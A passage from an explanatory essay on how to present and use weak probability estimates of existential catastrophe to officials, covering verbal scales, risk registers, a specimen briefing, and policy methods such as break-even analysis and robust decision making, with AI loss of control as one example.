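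Another remedy is to change the official meanings of phrases like "very unlikely" to fit the way people use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, found that readers understood scales based on common usage better than those of the IPCC and of US and British intelligence. With cut-offs based on American usage, about 40% of Australian and British readings matched the intended meaning, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. But people use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the IPCC does. A scale based on their usage would be even worse at separating 6% from 0.1%, so it wouldn't help much with existential risk.

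None of this research tested phrases for very low probabilities. The 2009 experiment left out "exceptionally unlikely", the IPCC's phrase for anything below 1%, and the large survey used the same four phrases as in the table above. Most of the sentences tested were about warming that had already happened or was under way. The closest to an unprecedented event was a sudden, large change in Atlantic Ocean circulation. The case for printing numbers is therefore strong for ordinary probabilities, but it applies to a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction only by analogy.

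### How officials react to numbers

In survey experiments with national security professionals, those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017, *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*). These findings contradict the objection that officials given numbers will treat a guess as hard fact and act rashly.

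The same study found that when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among those with the worst judgment. Tools like the AI Safety Camp tree ask users to fill in their own figures, so an adviser who hands a minister a blank tree should probably offer some brief practice first. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found, in a study of 1,894 national security officials, that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgments.

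Numbers also preserve information that is lost in words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the coarse categories that verbal scales imply, and the rounded forecasts were less accurate. But those forecasters were answering questions that were soon resolved, and some had become very good at it. Nobody has that kind of practice on the late branches of an existential risk tree, so the result justifies writing "6%" instead of "very unlikely", but not "5.8%" instead of "6%".

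### Ranges, confidence and trust

Officials may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. A total of 5,780 people read facts and figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with the uncertainty given as a numerical range, described in words, or left out. Stating uncertainty lowered trust only slightly, and mostly when it was expressed in words.

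That is encouraging, but someone had at least tried to measure those figures. A range of 2% to 15% for the end of civilisation is much stranger to read, and could easily make people trust the source less. It is still worth printing, because readers notice how wide a range is. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the IPCC's official range beside "very likely" typically allowed a spread of 23 percentage points around it, while those who saw a narrower range allowed 11. A builder who narrows the range to look competent will therefore mislead readers about how uncertain the estimate is.

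A range is also clearer than a statement of confidence. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it, and note that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. "A 6% risk, with low confidence" could mean the evidence is thin or the experts disagree, and some readers will take it to mean the risk is below 6%. It is better to say what is uncertain and how much the estimate could change.

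### Counting futures

A tree contains several conditional probabilities, and people are bad at combining them. They do better with natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from the same group. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women have breast cancer, and a test detects 8 of those 10 but gives a false alarm for 95 of the other 990. A woman who tests positive has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or about 8%. When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems like this in 1995, the students got 16% of them right when the information came as percentages and 46% when it came as counts.

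The example tree converts neatly:

- Out of 100 futures, D arrives in 50.
- Its safeguards fail in 10 of those 50, and 5 of the 10 end in catastrophe.
- Of the 50 futures without D, 1 ends in catastrophe from another cause.
- The total is 6 in 100.

This makes it hard to mistake "5 of the 10" for the overall risk. But nobody can count futures the way doctors can count the women in a screening problem, so "6 in 100 futures" may sound more factual than "a 6% chance". A writer who uses it should say that the counts illustrate a judgment.

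### Misreadings that trees invite

None of the experiments above gave people a risk tree to read, so there are no rates for the following mistakes. All five are easy to make with the example tree:

| Mistake | What the reader might say | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a conditional figure as the overall one | "There's a 50% chance of catastrophe." | "If D arrives and its safeguards fail, the chance of catastrophe is 50%." |
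| Taking an estimate as a measurement | "The risk is 0.06." | "The team judges the risk to be about 6%." |
| Merging extinction with other outcomes | "There's a 6% chance that everyone dies." | "There's a 6% chance of extinction or another permanent loss." |
| Carrying off one number as a person's view | "Her p(doom) is 6%." | "In 2026 she put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2126 at about 6%." |
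| Taking a low total as reassurance | "So it won't happen." | "It happens in about 6 of 100 such futures." |

The first mistake, quoting a conditional probability without its condition, is the most likely to reach a headline, because the most dramatic number in a tree is usually at the end of its worst path. Putting the condition at the start of the sentence helps, since a journalist then has to cut "if D arrives and its safeguards fail" deliberately.

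Decimals encourage the second mistake, because "0.06" and "6.0%" both look like readings from an instrument. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that even the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, one that treats probability as a frequency and one that treats it as a degree of belief. A reader who sees "very likely" in an IPCC report can't tell which kind produced it, which is another reason to label the basis of each number in a tree.

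The third mistake is to misread "existential catastrophe." Some readers think it means only extinction, while others think it means any huge disaster. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery. In the example tree, the safeguards fail without an existential catastrophe in 5 of 100 futures. The 6% excludes these futures, though millions of people might die in some of them.

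"P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. The term leaves out the definition of disaster, the deadline and the date of the estimate. For example, people can quote Carlsmith's 5% without mentioning its 2070 deadline or his later increase, and Christiano's figures without his warning about how imprecise they were.

The last mistake is easy to make because 6% is close to zero in everyday planning. Kent had the same worry about his readers. He explained that when an estimate called it "almost certain" that Castro would not shoot down an American spy plane, there was still an appreciable chance, perhaps 5%, that he would. A low total can also come from multiplying many timid guesses, so a reader should check the stages before feeling relieved.

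### The UK's risk register

Governments already publish rough likelihoods, and the UK's format has features worth copying. The 2025 register covers 89 risks, from rail accidents to pandemics. For each, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimate the chance that it will happen at least once within a fixed period. The period is two years for malicious acts, such as terrorism, and five years for everything else. The chance then gets a score:

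| Score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Each band is about five times as likely as the one below it, which is about as precise as a rough estimate can be. The register plots the likelihood score against a score for impact, so a reader can compare a flood with a cyberattack at a glance. On each risk's page, lines extending from the dot show how uncertain both scores are. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) replaced this edition in July 2026, and the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) keeps the same bands and periods. It puts a catastrophic pandemic in the 5–25% band.

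A long-run tree fits this format badly. If the example tree covers a century and its 6% is spread evenly, the chance in any five years is 1 − 0.94^(1/20), or 0.3%, which scores 2. If officials classed the same danger as malicious, they would use a two-year window, in which the chance is 0.1% and scores 1. An even spread is also a poor assumption for a technology that may not exist for decades. The register would show almost no risk from D until shortly before it arrived.

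The impact scale doesn't reach far enough either. Its top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so human extinction would score the same as a bad industrial disaster. Because a "reasonable" worst case excludes highly unlikely variations, the register may also omit the versions of a pandemic or war that could threaten everyone.

The UK government handles slower dangers separately. It calls them chronic risks, meaning long-term challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life, and it counts AI and climate change among them. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 and gives none of them a probability, on the grounds that probabilistic assessment works less well for such enduring and interconnected risks. Instead, it describes the current evidence and explores possible futures. It also suggests an exercise in which an organisation picks several risks, perhaps at random, writes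 scenarios that combine them, and follows one scenario over 20 years or more. This can help people notice connections they would have missed, but a minister can't use it to judge whether AI or engineered disease is the bigger danger.

The division between acute and chronic risks leaves a gap for sudden disasters that are unlikely soon but plausible later. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI falls into this gap. They say the classified assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks more than two years away, though the published register looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. They also report a minimum likelihood for inclusion of 1 in 100,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000 over a century. This equals Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. His estimates for supervolcanoes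 and asteroids are well below the minimum.

A parliamentary question in February 2026 asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk. The 2026 guide still treats AI as a chronic risk, but also requires officials to consider how it could make sudden emergencies worse. Anyone briefing ministers on a longer period will therefore need their own format.

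### A specimen briefing

The example tree has had no deadline so far, so this briefing gives it one of a hundred years:

> **Technology D and the risk of existential catastrophe by 2126**
>
> The team puts the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2126 at about 6%, with a plausible range of 2% to 15%. This means an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys most of the value of humanity's future. The figure is a judgment, since nobody can measure the risk of something that has never happened.
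>
> Picture 100 futures that match the team's estimates. D arrives in 50. Its safeguards fail in 10 of those, and 5 of the 10 end in catastrophe. One of the 50 futures without D also ends in catastrophe, from another cause.
>
> Two estimates matter most. If D arrives, its safeguards have a 20% chance of failing, but the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If they fail, the chance of catastrophe is 50%, but could be 10% to 90%. If both are at the bad end, the total is about 24%.
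>
> The total would rise to 10% if D arrived, and fall to 2% if D proved impossible. It would also fall to about 2% if testing brought the chance of safeguard failure down to 5%.
>
> The total leaves out other causes of catastrophe in futures where D arrives and its safeguards hold. It also assumes that whatever makes the safeguards fail doesn't make the consequences worse. Correcting either would probably raise it. Disasters that humanity recovers from are not in the total, though they could kill millions.
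>
> *Prepared by the D assessment team, December 2026. Annex: full tree, with the basis for each number.*

The outcome and deadline come first because every number in the tree depends on them. Vague descriptions of events can also distort how people read a probability. In the 2009 experiment, readers took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme" hot and cold days than in one about a specific rise in sea level, although the sentences differed in other ways.

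The briefing uses "about 6%" with no phrase such as "very unlikely" beside it. Budescu and his colleagues recommend using both, but their experiments compared words alone with words plus numbers, so they don't show whether adding a phrase to a number helps. Any standard phrase for 6% would make the risk sound smaller. If a department's rules require one, the percentage should appear beside it each time. "6 in 100" is also safer than "1 in 17", which a hurried reader could remember as 17%.

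The range of 2% to 15% covers the results of moving one estimate at a time across its plausible range, as well as the 14% that came from correcting two flaws in the tree's structure. The risk could still fall outside this range, so the briefing mentions the 24%. A minister who later learns that both key estimates were too low shouldn't feel that the team hid the possibility. A headline range of 1% to 24% would also have been defensible, but it might have been too wide to be useful.

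The 100 futures replace a diagram. They describe the whole tree in four sentences and give each count with the group it came from. The diagram belongs in the annex with the basis for each number, where an official's analysts can check the figures and change any they disagree with.

Only two branches get their own ranges, because the others barely move the total. Both sentences begin with "if", which makes their percentages harder to quote as the overall risk. The paragraph on what would change the total shows officials what to watch for and what research to commission. In this case, research on the safeguards could cut the estimate by more than half. The paragraph also prepares officials for the figure to change, so that they see a jump from 6% to 10% when D arrives as an expected update and not as an admission of error.

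The remaining caveats are all specific, and the briefing gives the direction of the error or a consequence for each. It leaves out a general warning that the future is uncertain, because that applies equally to every briefing and would take up space needed for the real omissions. It also makes no recommendation, because whether a 6% risk justifies restricting D depends on the downsides of the restrictions and how well they would work, and the tree includes neither.

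## Choosing policy when the probabilities are weak

The specimen briefing gives a minister a risk estimate of 6%, a range of 2% to 15% and no recommendation. The minister still has to decide what to fund and what to forbid. Some critics think numbers this weak should play no part in that decision.

### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a state that limits people's freedom must give reasons that reasonable people could accept. If it bases a limit on a probability estimate, someone must be able to defend that estimate. They know of three ways to defend one and argue that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

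A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. For AI, people suggest comparisons such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or keep control of it.

A forecaster can also use a theory. Astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones that nobody has observed, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

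The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about 100 million questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the higher logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. Someone who greatly overestimates the probability of rare disasters could therefore still look like an excellent forecaster.

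Those figures overstate the difficulty, because only 1 in 100 of the imaginary questions has a true probability below 1%. A few hundred separate rare events would make a much better test, but they could not include an extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about doom may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why forecasters might guess too low, because they think the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom.

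Narayanan and Kapoor's last worry is how officials use the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Someone who instead multiplies the probability by an almost unlimited loss will conclude that existential risk should always come first, however weak the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

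### What refusing a number leaves undecided

The objection is strong for the last branches of a tree, where forecasters have no useful track record. But a minister who refuses to use a probability estimate still has to choose, and rejecting a measure means acting as if its benefits were smaller than its costs.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves judge that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, so they tell governments not to do it. A reader replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in that judgment either. The reader liked their proposal to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

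The burden of proof is a better defence because it concerns legitimacy and doesn't require a probability. It is a strong argument against a ban on publishing AI models, but a much weaker one against funding safety research, which restricts nobody. It also rests on the assumption that leaving developers alone is neutral, although the people D might kill haven't agreed to that risk.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that even the direction of a policy's effects can be uncertain. For example, keeping powerful AI in a few hands could make everyone depend on the same few systems, so a single flaw or leak would do more damage. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would help whatever AI turns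 out to be.

They also cautiously recommend measures such as releasing models openly, which they admit could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This is hard to reconcile with their preference for policies that do no harm if a key assumption is wrong, though they tell governments to be ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) says explicitly that precaution is sometimes warranted. It asks for a stronger justification when a measure acts on harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who didn't cause it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The paper argues that restrictions on AI models delay wide access to similar models by a few months at most. It also notes that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software, which later made online banking possible. The argument is mainly about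 criminals and terrorists misusing AI, so it is a weaker answer to people who fear losing control of the AI itself.

One of those people is Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone, and he wants to pause AI development now. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes that he expects to stay unresolved until it is too late to change course. This is close to the kind of number Narayanan and Kapoor reject, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a pause were effective and had few downsides, it could be worthwhile even at 5%. It would be pointless at 50% if it didn't work.

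People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on the risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits. Yet *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor 2025), written jointly by members of the two camps, reports that their near-term policy priorities largely converge despite fundamental disagreement about the long run.

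### Break-even analysis

A researcher on the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, suggests starting with the decision, because a probability of doom matters only for particular choices. Break-even analysis does this. It calculates how bad the catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost:

break-even loss = cost of the measure / reduction in P(X)

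Suppose a $1 billion research programme would cut the chance that D's safeguards fail by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18:

1. The reduction in P(X) is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.005, or half a percentage point.
2. The break-even loss is $1 billion / 0.005 = $200 billion.
3. If the programme's effect on the risk is ten times smaller, the break-even loss is $2 trillion.

The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so an existential catastrophe would cost far more than either threshold. The minister can therefore approve the programme without knowing whether the right reduction is 0.5 or 0.05 percentage points. Discounting later losses makes little difference. If the catastrophe would come in 50 years and the government discounts at 3% a year, the first threshold rises from $200 billion to about $880 billion.

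The calculation uses how much a policy changes P(X), not P(X) itself. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor used asteroids to explain why. If people are sure to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction from asteroids is about zero, but people still need to deflect them. Whoever builds the tree therefore has to calculate it twice, once with the policy and once without it.

### When a factor of ten changes the choice

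Whether an error matters depends on how far the measure is from its threshold. The table values an existential catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, an invented figure, and compares three measures:

| Measure | Effect at the best estimate | If it prevents a tenth as much risk from D | Does the choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research costing $1 billion that cuts safeguard failures by a tenth | Worth $5 trillion | Worth $500 billion | No |
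| Licensing that costs $5 trillion and halves safeguard failures | Worth $25 trillion | Worth $2.5 trillion | Yes |
| Controls that halve safeguard failures but carry a 0.5% chance of permanent tyranny | Total risk falls by 2 points | Total risk rises by 0.25 points | Yes |

The research programme passes by a factor of 5,000, so it would still pass after a tenfold error. Licensing passes by a factor of only five, so the same error could make it fail. Someone who puts the loss from the catastrophe at $10,000 trillion could still support licensing, so people would then have to debate how much the future is worth.

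Valuing the future more highly doesn't by itself justify the controls, because it also makes the tyranny a greater loss. The choice depends on the ratio of the risk they remove to the risk they add, and we usually can't use a tree to estimate either one to within a factor of ten. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that when Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training the most advanced AI, the entrepreneur Max Hodak associated a training ban with "an exhaustive surveillance state". Hendrycks and Hodak could agree on the risk from AI and still disagree about a ban if they differed on how likely it was to lead to such a state.

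An error in a probability doesn't change which of two options is better if it scales the benefits of both equally. If two research programmes cost the same and one prevents twice as many safeguard failures, that one is the better choice whether 5% or 50% of failures lead to catastrophe. But that probability does matter when comparing either programme with asteroid defence, because an error in it changes only the estimated benefit of the research.

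Break-even analysis doesn't remove the danger of Pascal's wager. If avoiding an existential catastrophe is valued at $1,000 trillion, a $1 billion programme breaks even by lowering the risk by one in a million. Rough probability trees are too imprecise to detect an effect that small, or even to show whether it is positive. Passing the break-even test therefore means very little without some reason to expect a much larger effect. The research programme has a good case because there is some reason to expect an effect thousands of times larger.

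### Robust decision making

When a choice is close, or a measure carries its own risks, break-even analysis may not settle it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, propose looking for a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Their method, robust decision making, works roughly like this:

1. List the uncertainties, the available policies, the ways in which policies could affect outcomes, and the measures of success that different people care about.
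2. Use a computer to combine these into hundreds to millions of futures.
3. Run each policy through every future and compare it with the best alternative there. The shortfall is called regret.
4. Search for what the futures in which a policy fails have in common.
5. Change the policy to deal with those failures, then test it again.

The fifth step often produces an adaptive plan, which specifies signs to watch for and what to do if they appear. When Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, none of their fixed strategies proved robust, so they turned to adaptive ones. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes one such mechanism for climate policy, a "safety valve" that ensures emissions fall but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

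The example tree can illustrate this choice with two uncertainties. D could be easy to contain, with a 1% chance of catastrophe once it arrives, or hard to contain, with a 40% chance. Strict controls would halve the chance of catastrophe but would create a 0.1% chance of permanent tyranny if they are accountable, or a 3% chance if they are easy to abuse.

A research programme cuts the danger by a tenth. An adaptive plan starts with the research and switches to strict controls if early tests suggest that D is hard to contain. The tests catch 80% of hard cases and give false alarms in 10% of easy ones. All these numbers are invented. The table shows the percentage chance of catastrophe from D or from the controls:

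| Policy | Easy D, accountable controls | Easy D, abusable controls | Hard D, accountable controls | Hard D, abusable controls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 9.9 |
| Research only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 18 | 18 | 7.9 |
| Strict controls now | 0.35 | 3.25 | 10.1 | 13 | 2.8 |
| Adaptive plan | 0.44 | 0.73 | 11.7 | 14 | 1.6 |

Research alone fails if D is hard to contain. Strict controls fail if D is easy to contain and the controls are easy to abuse. The adaptive plan is within 1.6 points of the best policy in every column, though it is never the best itself.

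Its weak point is the warning, because if the tests catch fewer than about 65% of hard cases, strict controls have the smaller maximum regret. Irving's argument matters here because someone who expects the important disputes to stay open until it is too late should doubt that the warning will come in time. In that case, better tests for D would be more useful than a better estimate of the total risk.

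### Expected value and sets of probabilities

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every column. In the original tree, D leads to catastrophe 10% of the time, which matches a 23% chance that D is hard to contain. With that 23% and even odds that the controls are easy to abuse, the average risk is about 5% for doing nothing, 4.5% for research, 4% for strict controls and 3.4% for the adaptive plan. Lempert (2020) accepts that methods that start from agreed assumptions work well when uncertainty is limited, but Irving and a typical superforecaster wouldn't agree on the 23%.

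They could use a set of probabilities, keeping every figure that someone in the discussion finds reasonable, and check whether the choice of plan depends on which is right. With the same even odds about abuse, the adaptive plan has the lowest average risk for any chance of a hard D between about 3% and 48%, so someone who puts that chance at 5% can support the same plan as someone who puts it at 40%.

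If the set runs from 1% to 60%, it no longer favors a single policy. Research alone is best at the bottom, strict controls are best at the top, and the adaptive plan is best in between. The set still rules out doing nothing because, leaving aside its cost, research always lowers the risk. Choosing among the other three policies requires a further criterion, such as avoiding the worst case, and people can reasonably disagree about which criterion to use.

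Robust decision making still relies on judgments about probability, even though it assigns no probabilities to the futures it compares, because somebody has to decide which futures to include. For example, adding a future in which strict controls have a 50% chance of ending in tyranny would make research alone the policy with the smallest maximum regret. That would distort the choice if the future is absurd, and deciding whether it is absurd means judging how probable it is.

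The method also needs a believable model of how policies affect outcomes. Such a model is easier to build for transport planning, where Lempert describes tests of a regional plan for Sacramento, than for a technology nobody has built. For an existential risk tree, the simplest parts of the method may be the most useful, namely writing down the conditions under which each policy fails and deciding in advance what would count as a warning.

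### Thresholds for AI risk

Some AI companies have already set thresholds for cyberattack risk. Magic, for example, considers the risk critical if its model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these company thresholds and found that many rely only on tests of what a model can do, or on narrow scenarios with little evidence behind them.

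One proposal is to use a Bayesian network to connect test results to actual harm. The network would combine benchmarks, simulated attacks and reports of real incidents, and people could update it as evidence arrived. The proposal uses AI-assisted phishing, where fraudsters trick people into giving away passwords or money, as an example, but doesn't include a definitive threshold.

This approach requires a builder to replace vague branches with measurable ones. Cybercrime provides many events to measure. In one 2025 case, for example, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent against 17 organisations in a month. Existential risk provides far fewer, and an uncertain branch near the end of a tree makes the threshold for safeguard failure uncertain too. Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most a 1% chance of catastrophe once D arrives. If half of all safeguard failures lead to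 catastrophe, the safeguards can fail no more than 2% of the time. If the true share is somewhere between 10% and 90%, that threshold could be anywhere from 10% to 1.1%.

Regulators may want such models before anyone agrees on how to build them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, published in September 2026, draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it. Traditional methods from nuclear power and aerospace assume engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but they can't do that for AI that people use for almost anything.

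They conclude that progress will also depend on independent evaluation, disclosing different amounts of detail to different audiences, and institutions that keep the models up to date. So a tree that informs regulation needs good numbers, an owner and a maintenance budget, which is much more than most rough trees have.

### Planning by capability

Other planners leave the probabilities out and ask what a government would need to be able to do. The UK had pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that its preparations didn't anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as the COVID-19 virus did.

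They propose a procedure for AI crises with three steps:

1. Build a library of scenarios for four threats: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, give eight combinations to cover.
2. Rate each government capability in every scenario. Raters ask whether it applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do.
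3. Choose a decision rule and see which capabilities come out on top.

In a pilot, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every scoring rule. Governments could start building both without first agreeing on the risk. But under a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions scored in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use scored in 32%. A government that follows the usual ranking could therefore be well coordinated but unable to stop a crisis.

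The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team did the ratings itself, with at most two per capability and scenario. Mengesha and colleagues present the results as illustrations. The procedure needs tree branches detailed enough for officials to work out who would act and with what powers, but it doesn't need probabilities for them. A branch such as "a stolen model is running on rented computers abroad" is specific enough, while "safeguards fail" is too vague.

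### Scenarios with and without probabilities

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, recommends treating AI forecasts the way military planners treat a possible war over Taiwan. They prepare for the war even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible, serious and difficult to handle. The review recommends planning for several AI futures and agreeing on triggers for rethinking the plans. Possible triggers include AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

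They also want forecasts to be conditional on decisions. Telling a minister that an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether any action would change that chance. A tree should therefore give separate probabilities for each policy under consideration, which break-even analysis also requires.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five worlds, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn", as possibilities to explore. Mengesha and colleagues found that every crisis in their library fits at least two of the five, though more of the crises resemble "Take-off" than "Slow Burn". Scenarios like these can reveal branches missing from a tree, and people can discuss them together even if they would never agree on probabilities.

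But planners may still give some scenarios more weight without meaning to. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards terrorism, though nobody had to claim that it made up 80% of the danger. A planner can check for this by grouping the scenarios under the branches of a tree and asking whether the share in each group is deliberate.

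*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team imagine disasters in detail and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues want the two jobs kept independent and repeated, so that people imagine more of the possible disasters. In a tree, that would move probability from the residual branch into named ones. They expect the process to reduce both complacency and exaggerated fear. Because splitting a branch tends to raise its total estimated probability, the underwriters should also estimate each broad category before they read the stories.
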